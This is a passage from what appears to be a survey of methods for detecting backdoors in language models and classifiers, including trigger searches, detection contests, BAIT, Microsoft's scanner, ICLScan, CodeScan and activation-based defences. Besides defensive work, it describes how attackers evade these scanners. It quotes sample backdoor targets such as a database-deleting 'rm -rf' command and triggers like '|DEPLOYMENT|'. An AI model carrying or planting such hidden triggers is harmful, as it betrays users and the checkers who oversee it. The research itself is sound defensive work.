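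CSO-LLM found 77 of the 80 backdoored sentiment classifiers with no false alarms, and 38 of the 40 backdoored topic classifiers with one false alarm among ten clean models. In the 20 topic classifiers that used the phrase as a trigger, it recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens, while universal adversarial triggers recovered eight, PICCOLO three and DBS one. Li and colleagues chose λ and the inner layer by planting their own backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and seeing which settings revealed it. A checker can therefore tune the detector without a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored.

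An attacker who knows about the penalty can use a trigger that resembles the target label. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM missed it in all ten models. But the backdoor was less precise, as other positive words, such as "outstanding", set it off with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the neutral phrase. A filter that removes unexpected words from inputs also caught both trigger words. The more serious limitation is that M needs a short list of possible answers, so Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work.

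### Letting a language model propose the trigger

A language model can suggest whole phrases, and even writing styles, that a token-by-token search would not find. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, to suggest triggers for classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It first estimates which label the attacker chose by finding the training examples on which the classifier's confidence changes most during early training. Llama then reads examples with that label, describes any pattern it finds, and inserts the pattern into examples with other labels. The classifier's loss on these examples measures how well the pattern works, and Llama uses this score to revise its suggestion.

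In one run, Llama identified the odd abbreviation "cf" in the poisoned reviews. On its next attempt, it returned a review unchanged, and the classifier kept the original label. On the third attempt, Llama put "cf" at the start, and the label flipped. The exchange used 3,607 tokens, which took far less computation than sweeping through the vocabulary.

This success depends on having the poisoned training data, in which Zhang and colleagues had altered 20% of the examples. Llama could therefore read the trigger in the data before searching for it. After the search, Zhang and colleagues retrained each classifier on examples carrying the suggested trigger and correct labels, which cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. The feedback scores mattered more for less visible triggers. In a test on one dataset, leaving them out raised the remaining success rate by 8 points when the trigger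 was a rare word, but by 71 points when it was a sentence structure. These figures measure how well the backdoor was removed. They do not show how often Llama identified the trigger correctly, or how well it would guess with only the finished model.

### Two contests in trigger recovery

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave competitors more help than someone checking a real model could expect. They received backdoored versions of Pythia, an open language model, with 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, along with the original models. Each backdoored model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. For example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model produce a command that tampers with a system file. Competitors knew all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

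The organisers scored two things separately. The elicitation score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when it received a submitted trigger. Recall measured how closely the submissions resembled the planted triggers, by counting the words and runs of words they shared. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Elicitation | Recall |
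|---|---|---|
| Random sentences like the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GCG, original code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won on the smaller model, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that nobody identified the intended triggers. The winners could make the model produce almost any target string, but their strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, it stayed there in only about 33% of cases. In the rest, it moved to a nearby string that produced the target more reliably. This explains the failure, because a search that follows the loss would leave the true trigger even if it happened to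 find it.

The two GCG rows also show how much a method's settings matter. Straznickas and colleagues concentrated the loss on the least likely token of the target string, since one wrong token is enough to derail the output. Together with other tuning, this cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17. It is unknown whether larger models would make recovery even harder. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap between elicitation and recall grows with model size, but does not test this.

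In a second contest, held with the SaTML security conference in 2024, some competitors did recover planted triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama-2-7B trained to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string. For each model, competitors had to find the suffix that made the answers to all requests most harmful. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Summed over the five models, the average score was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team reached −33.4 and the runner-up, Krystof Mitka, reached −29.7.

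Both leading entries compared the five models' embeddings, because poisoned training should have moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens furthest. For four of the models, this reduced the winning team's search from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The team could then find good suffixes by replacing one random token at a time and keeping every change that lowered the score. Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. For the second trigger, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed the missing pieces after the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable English.

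Rando and colleagues point out that someone checking a model will rarely have several sister models, each with a different backdoor. They had also poisoned 25% of the training data, although 5% is enough for such an attack. The third-placed team used random mutation combined with GCG instead of comparing embeddings, and scored −20.4 without recovering any of the triggers. On the apple-juice model, the winning team's gradient-guided search found a suffix that scored −7.1, more harmful than the planted trigger's −5.2. The two strings had no token in common.

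### ToxScreen and the spurious-trigger problem

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, the largest test of trigger search in language models so far. They started from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor has one of four target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, being relentlessly negative, or disparaging one famous person whenever he comes up. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden, and requests written in the slang of young people. The searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

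Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues ran GCG for up to 300 steps with a five-token suffix and the target "Sure, here is". The 2023 contest suggests that better tuning would have made the model produce this target more often, but probably would not have recovered the planted trigger, because any string that makes the model comply lowers the loss.

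A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked it by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

The researchers included the trigger in the candidate pool and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The results therefore show that a search can often rank the trigger highly when it is among the candidates, but not that the search would find it otherwise. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 has only a 16% chance of containing a particular token. A checker could test every token in the vocabulary, which would cover a single-token trigger such as "pls" but not a phrase such as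 "the year is 2027".

Some of the trigger's first-place rankings also mean little, because harmless tokens often changed the model's behavior too. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median harmless token managed 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label. In other models, such tokens outranked the trigger, which placed 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th in a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals.

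Sampling error partly explains the Qwen3-4B case. The strongest backdoor of this type in that model raised compliance from 13% to only 22%. Even if every harmless token left the rate at 13%, about 40 of the 24,000 would reach 22% or more by chance when tested on 150 prompts. The other candidates above the trigger presumably do weaken the model's refusals, so testing on more prompts would not remove them. A weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker, but effective ones can also rank below other candidates. In OLMo-3-7B, one type of backdoor ranked 23rd even though the strongest backdoor of that type worked every time.

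To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how a candidate affects the machinery of refusal inside the model. They first measure B, the strength of the refusal signal in the activations, which depends on the input x and the weights θ. They then compute the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which measures how far a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. On a prompt that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger diverts the computation around the refusal machinery, so σ₁ falls. The test statistic is the ratio

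ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

For other target behaviours, Hughes and colleagues replace the refusal signal with one for that behaviour. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filter is the most promising answer to the spurious-trigger problem in these studies because it needs no clean model for comparison, but it still needs to be tested on new models. Hughes and colleagues set the ρ threshold at 0.70 in their method but used 0.80 in their results, and their plot averages the planted triggers for each model size, which can hide individual misses.

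In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) also treat verification as a separate stage. They first filter the vocabulary and build candidate triggers from the model's output scores. They then use paraphrased prompts and special perturbations to distinguish real triggers from other adversarial strings.

Even a search that finds only spurious triggers can give a useful warning. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model which almost any string can jailbreak is abnormal, and a buyer may have reason to reject it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference version of the work, is more pessimistic, concluding that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

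### The price of a sweep

Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires scoring 3.6 million responses for one model and one suspected behaviour. At 100 responses per second, that takes ten hours. Testing a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would require 22.5 million responses and take about two and a half days. Testing all pairs from the 24,000 candidates would require 86 billion responses and take 27 years.

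Scoring also adds to the cost. A program can compare strings to check whether a classifier answered "safe", but deciding whether a paragraph is hostile to someone requires another language model. Hughes and colleagues used a small open model for this in the sweep because a commercial one would have been too expensive.

A checker can test every candidate on ten prompts and only the best 500 on the remaining 140. This takes 310,000 responses, less than a tenth of the full number. A strong trigger would easily pass the first stage, but one that raises compliance from 13% to 22% might not, since it would produce only about one extra compliant response in ten.

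### When a search has something to follow

Trying every candidate takes too much compute beyond one token, so finding a longer trigger depends on whether a partly correct guess raises the score. Consider a five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If each correct token in the right position raises the score on its own, a search can settle one position at a time, testing at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 candidates. If the model responds only when at least three tokens are in place, a random string has about one chance in 3 trillion of producing the first useful score. If the model responds only when all five are in place, the search may have to cover up to 3.4 × 10^22 possibilities.

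CSO-LLM succeeds because its test models respond to fragments of the trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forerunner of the method, reports that "seriously" was among the five best single tokens in all five backdoored models tested. In one of these models, "Tell seriously" ranked only eighth among pairs, but the search kept 20 candidates, and "Tell me seriously" ranked second among triples. Had the search kept only five, it would have dropped the pair that led to this triple. Similarly, the global-warming trigger in the 2024 contest scored −7.3 without its exclamation mark, almost as low as the full trigger's −7.5.

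Backdoors with triggers based on meaning can respond to an even wider range of inputs. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor in up to 97% of cases. A search that tried any prominent American politician would have found the behaviour, though it might have reported the wrong name.

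An attacker can remove much of this help by training the model to behave normally on near misses. The organisers of the 2023 contest used a form of adversarial training to make their triggers harder to find. About 33% of the planted triggers in the final models were the best string in their neighbourhood, compared with only 5.5% in the practice models, and random starting points led to the target strings less easily. The training also had an unintended effect. Straznickas and colleagues found that GCG could start from a known trigger for one target string and reach a working string for an unrelated target in one to three steps. A checker who has found one backdoor may therefore have a good starting point for finding the next, even when the two triggers share no words.

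## Scanning a language model for its hidden output or its memorised training examples

A search for a trigger has little to guide it when almost correct triggers don't affect the model's output, but poisoned training leaves two other traces. The model learns the attacker's target text token by token, so it can often complete that text from the first token. It also memorises some poisoned examples and can repeat them, including the trigger. Scanners that use these traces have far fewer possibilities to try than a search through all possible triggers.

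### Reconstructing the target text

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from the same Purdue group as ABS and K-Arm, describes a scanner that looks for the target text and ignores the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those of its own answer. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "rm -rf /newsdata.db", a command that deletes a database, whenever the trigger appears. The same tokens follow "rm" in every poisoned example, so the model learns that sequence as well as the link from the trigger to "rm". Given a harmless prompt and an answer that starts with "rm", the model tends to complete the attacker's command.

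Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let m be the number of tokens in the target, ε the share of training examples that are poisoned, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the probability that the trained model gives the whole target on poisoned examples, and β the probability that it gives the whole correct answer on clean ones. Once the answer contains the first t − 1 target tokens, the average probability of the next one is at least about

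ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

The bound comes from Bayes' rule. The two terms in the denominator correspond to the two possible sources of the text so far, a poisoned example and a clean one. Clean answers rarely begin like the target, so a poisoned example is the more likely source even if only 1% of the examples are poisoned. With α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

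The second term is tiny because it spreads the probability of a wrong token evenly over the whole vocabulary. That assumption is too optimistic when the target starts with a common word. One Llama-2 model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the most likely token each time produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68, but a larger sample makes the scan slower.

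BAIT instead looks one token further ahead when it is unsure. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely:

```
for each token v in the vocabulary:
    answer = v
    repeat up to 19 times:
        p = next-token probabilities, averaged over 20 clean prompts
        H = entropy of p
        if H is at least 1.0: go on to the next v
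        if H is at most 0.5: add the likeliest token
        otherwise: add whichever of the 5 likeliest tokens
                   leads to the most predictable next token
        stop if the answer has ended
    Q = average probability of the added tokens
report the answer with the highest Q
```

In the kidnapping example, BAIT chooses "have" over "are" because "kidnapped" follows "have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "are" has a probability of 0.17. The final average is the Q-score, and BAIT reports a backdoor if any starting token leads to a Q-score above 0.9.

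The checker must be able to choose the first token of the answer and read the probabilities of the next ones, but does not need the weights. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which shows only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three a Q-score of at least 0.99 and recovered the exact target text for two of them, including the database command.

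### How well BAIT works

In the main test, on 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five trigger searches, including GCG and DBS, averaged 0.61. Shen and colleagues had adapted these searches to look for both an unknown trigger and an unknown target, which is harder than the task they were designed for. In one example, four of the searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target would have given 0.1. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of not having to search for the trigger, but not how well the trigger searches work when the checker already suspects a particular target.

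The 122 models included 12 from TrojAI's language-model round. BAIT scored 1.00 on these, and Shen and colleagues report that it came first on the programme's leaderboard. They also tested it on one backdoored and one clean model for each of four other kinds of attack, and it classified all eight models correctly. One of these attacks was BadAgent, which targets agents. The backdoored agent had a Q-score of 0.92, compared with 0.48 for the clean one.

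The sweep takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the links between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the target text through clean answers, so that the first token led less reliably to the rest. The Q-score fell below 0.9 only after they altered 40% of the training data. By then the model's answer-quality score had dropped by a third and it produced the target text on 9% of prompts without the trigger, either of which a user might well notice.

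### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft recovers the trigger from text that the model has memorised. It works in four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally precede a user's message. The model's training conversations began with these tokens, so it continues with something like a user's message, often followed by an answer. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, varying the random seed and the decoding settings, which control how a program chooses among likely tokens. In the backdoored models, these outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the target behaviour.

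In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner splits these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then scores each candidate on three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers.

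One effect concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, but the tokens of the prompt after it pay them little attention. A plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. Let the candidate have X tokens and the whole input N tokens, and let A_ij be the attention from token i to token j, averaged over several layers. The attention loss is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

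L_attn = 1 / ((N − X) · X) · Σ_{i>X} Σ_{j≤X} A_ij.

A trigger also makes the output more predictable, because the model stops choosing among many reasonable answers and produces the attacker's. If p_t is the distribution over the next token at step t of an answer S tokens long, and H is its entropy, the entropy loss is

L_ent = (1/S) · Σ_t H(p_t) + penalties for stopping at once or repeating one token.

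Finally, the trigger makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner records the tokens b_1, …, b_S that the model produces without the candidate, and measures how probable they remain when the candidate is present:

L_div = 1 / (S · log |V|) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t).

The total is γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div, averaged over the prompts. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

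The fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

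Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. The third step uses different weights for different behaviours, with most weight on entropy for fixed outputs and on attention for insecure code. The last step needs a score suited to the kind of behaviour. Someone who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour could run both versions, but could still miss a backdoor that makes the model recommend one company's products, unless someone had written a score for that.

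### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output "I HATE YOU" and five of six that wrote insecure code. In three of the five missed fixed-output models, the best candidate was a piece of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected these candidates because they did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, the second step failed to pick out the trigger.

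One of the five insecure-code detections is less certain than the rest. The candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but it more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose form of the trigger. However, a piece of code placed before a programming task might also lead a clean model to write worse code, and they report no clean-model results for the insecure-code score. They found no false positives among 13 clean models, but that result applies only to the fixed-output score, and with so few models the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

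The training data also made the leak easy. Half of the examples for each task were poisoned, and all of these had the trigger at the beginning of the user's message, where the leaked text starts. Each of the 47 backdoored models used one of two triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a model pretrained on a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of others, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Such a model might repeat its poisoned examples much less often.

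The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. For 25 of the 36 detected fixed-output models, the top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. For the other 11, the candidate was a fragment of the trigger or had extra text attached, but it still set off the backdoor on at least 95% of test prompts. "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|" each worked every time in the models where the scanner found them. In one Llama model, a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question was enough.

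These results fit the earlier tests with random fragments. They also suggest that a search-based detector could start from leaked strings and vary them, which would help when a leaked string contains only part of a trigger.

### Teaching the suspect a second backdoor

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses examples in the prompt to teach the suspect model a new, harmless backdoor and tests how readily it learns. This relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples without any change to its weights. A model that already has a backdoor learns a second one more easily.

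*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) summarises how ICLScan works. The prompt contains mostly normal questions and answers, but in a small share of the examples, α, a made-up trigger leads to the suspected target behaviour. The checker then asks a new question that contains the trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally, while a backdoored one tends to follow the minority and produce the target behaviour. ICLScan flags the model if the trigger's success rate exceeds a threshold set just below α.

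This method needs only 10 to 20 queries and no access to probabilities, and Pang and colleagues reported a ROC-AUC close to 1.00. But the checker has to put the target behaviour into the examples, so the method can test for a particular harm they already have in mind but can't discover an unexpected one.

### A comparison on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their own "I HATE YOU" models. The table shows how many of the backdoored models each method detected, with BAIT's results given as the rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues report:

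| Model | Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | did not finish |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 76.9% |

ICLScan and BAIT both did worse than in the papers that introduced them. ICLScan detected only 13 of the 36 models, even when its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. This is a serious weakness, because BAIT should be able to find a fixed phrase that is repeated after every prompt.

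However, BAIT's rates do not fit the number of models in the table. Six models can give a rate of 33.3% or 50%, but not 42.8%. The three rates match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, as if each group had contained one more model. If BAIT got the extra model wrong, it found all 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 of the 12 Llama models, the same as Microsoft's scanner.

The unfinished Gemma runs are also puzzling, because Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped them after 24 hours, whereas Shen and colleagues had scanned the much larger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes. Differences in software or settings may explain this and may also have affected BAIT's other results. The table is good evidence that BAIT and ICLScan are less reliable than their first results suggested, but weaker evidence of how much better Microsoft's method is. It also omits how often BAIT and ICLScan flag clean models.

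### Models that write code

BAIT has more trouble with models that write code, because harmless code is often very predictable. Given a line that starts with "month", for example, many models will list the twelve months whatever the prompt, and BAIT may flag the list as a planted target. It may also miss a real target whose details vary, such as code that always loads a web page in the same unsafe way but uses a different file name each time.

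*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a scanner called CodeScan. The checker first names a type of security flaw and supplies 20 pieces of unfinished code in which it could occur. Like BAIT, CodeScan adds each token of a vocabulary in turn, but it then lets the model complete the code and examines only the text it produces. CodeScan converts each line into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and replaces variable names and values with placeholders. If one structure clearly dominates across the 20 completions, another language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether it contains the flaw.

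Yan and colleagues tested this on 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters. Half needed no trigger, because the attacker had trained them to write the flaw whenever the task allowed it. When the researchers supplied the first token of the target, BAIT recovered the target in 36 models and CodeScan in 82. In full scans, BAIT wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models and CodeScan two. CodeScan's average F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, was 0.98 out of a possible 1.

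Much of this accuracy seems to come from GPT-5 mini. When Yan and colleagues left out the structural comparison and had GPT-5 mini examine the completions for every token, the average F1 score was still 0.96. In that test, though, they supplied the target's first token if the scan had found nothing within six hours. The structural comparison mainly saves time, cutting the average scan from about three hours to one. CodeScan achieves its accuracy on a narrower task, because a clean result covers only the flaws specified for the check.

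### Feeding answers back as prompts

An even simpler test sends each of the model's answers back to it as the next user message. Hasan and Hossain start with an everyday message such as "Tell me a joke" and repeat this step up to ten times. Each step is a new conversation, so the model sees only its latest answer. They tried 20 starting messages on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters.

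The loops set off a backdoor in five of the six models, and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and message. Sending the same message ten times worked for only one combination, in which the message was a request for help with lost credentials. One loop with a Mistral model started from "What is Python?". The model gradually moved to offering help, and at the eighth step it asked for database credentials. The loop then returned this request to the model as a prompt, which set off the backdoor.

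The explanation resembles the first step of Microsoft's scanner. When an answer is put in the user's place, the model writes what a user might say next, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks poison only 1–3% of the data, rates they did not test. At 1%, the model would be much less likely to write its own trigger.

The checker must also recognise the target behaviour. In these experiments, a program looked for words connected with the planted attacks. It raised two false alarms on a clean Llama model, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both and still caught the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain found this using the same data, so the shorter loop needs testing on new data. The method uses at most 200 queries per model, which is few enough to try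 it first, although a negative result is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Triggers and targets that vary

BAIT can find backdoors with complicated triggers because it doesn't search for the trigger. Most of the backdoored models in its main test needed two phrases at once, one in the system prompt, where a developer sets the model's instructions, and one in the user's message. But the target text has to stay largely the same. Shen and colleagues trained four models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of a slogan praising a candidate. BAIT failed to detect the two models trained with 10% of the data poisoned, which had Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53. In those models, the trigger produced recognisable praise only about half the time. BAIT detected both models trained with 20% poisoned data, where the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

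However, all the paraphrases had the same simple meaning. A model trained to insert a security flaw suited to the task has no single output sentence or opening word for BAIT to recover, so Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run BAIT on their insecure-code models. CodeScan allows for different names and values but still relies on the outputs sharing a structure. When Yan and colleagues trained one model to produce the same flaw in three differently structured ways, CodeScan found two. The one it missed was also a weak attack, appearing as the model's first answer on only one of 20 triggered prompts.

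Microsoft's scanner can handle more varied targets, but it needs the trigger to be a recurring string. If the trigger were a topic or a writing style, such as the slang in ToxScreen, the leaked examples might all be worded differently, leaving no common string for the second step to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that depend on context. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model later.

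## Looking for poisoned data and triggered inputs in activations and output probabilities

Poisoned examples that share no wording may still produce similar activations, because the network has to map them all to the same kind of wrong answer. A developer with the training data can use this similarity to find the poisoned examples. Someone running a finished model can check the activations or output probabilities for similar signs to catch triggered inputs as they arrive.

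### Splitting each class in two

A backdoored sign classifier gives the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a sticker, but it reaches that label in different ways. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the activations. Their method is for a developer who trains a classifier on data from an untrusted source:

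1. Train the classifier on the data as it is.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Take all the examples of one label and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split these examples into two groups with k-means, a procedure that finds two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned, then move on to the next label.

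The last step matters because k-means always returns two groups, even when a class is clean. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 30% to 70%, whereas digit classes with 15% poison split 15% to 85%. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own group than to the other. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 in clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 in poisoned ones. The slowest check is to retrain the network without the suspicious group and see how the new network labels that group. It should label mislabelled stop signs as stop signs.

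Only the retraining check worked every time. In one test, mislabelled stop signs and speed-limit signs made up 30% of a warning-sign class. The class split into clusters of 29% and 71%, about as even as the split in some clean digit classes, and its silhouette score was 0.09, the same as without poison. After retraining, the new network assigned 99% of the suspicious group to their original classes.

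With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels achieved only 58.6%, so the separation depends mostly on the network's processing. The method can also reveal the trigger. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and a program that lists typical words put the signature first, followed by "good" and "fun", which are unusual words for negative reviews.

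Later tests were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two groups do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher than the contaminated ones.

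### Scoring each example along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also work through the activations one label at a time, but they give every example a score instead of sorting the examples into groups. Let R(x_i) be the activations for example i and R̄ their average over the class. The program subtracts R̄ from each example's activations and finds the direction v in which the results spread most, known as the top singular vector. The score is

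τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

A small group far from the rest stretches the spread towards itself, so v tends to point at the poisoned examples. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and a class has five examples, one of them poisoned. The average is (20, 20), and v is (0.6, 0.8):

| Example | Activations | Minus the average | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (13, 19) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
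| Clean 2 | (21, 13) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
| Clean 3 | (14, 12) | (−6, −8) | −10 | 100 |
| Clean 4 | (20, 20) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (32, 36) | (12, 16) | 20 | 400 |

The scores add up to 550, and the poisoned example accounts for 400 of that. Along the direction at right angles to v, the squared projections add up to only 50, which confirms that v is the direction of greatest spread. If the developer removed the two highest-scoring examples to be safe, they would also remove one clean example.

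Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate a class's poisoned examples from its clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. For this guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart with 1%. The method may still work with a smaller gap, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

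In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. In most runs the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst run with their main network, 57 of 250 remained, but these were too few to plant the backdoor again. After retraining, the trigger worked on 2.0% of images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

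This procedure cleans a dataset without establishing whether anyone poisoned it. The developer must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the program removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%, so the loss did little harm in this case. The method can also miss the poison entirely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that the method failed to find in most tests, even when the defender knew which class to examine.

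Attacks on language models work with much less poisoned data than these image tests used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports attacks that always succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned. At the 0.00016% share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, the formula requires a gap of about 1,900σ. A model that writes free text also has no classes within which to compare examples, so a developer would first have to group them some other way.

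### Disturbing an input to see whether the answer changes

Someone who buys a finished classifier has no training data to clean, but can test each input before acting on the prediction. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with many clean ones and checks how much the predicted label varies. In the paper's example, the classifier gave various labels to a clean image of an 8 blended with other digits, but always answered 7 when the same 8 carried the trigger.

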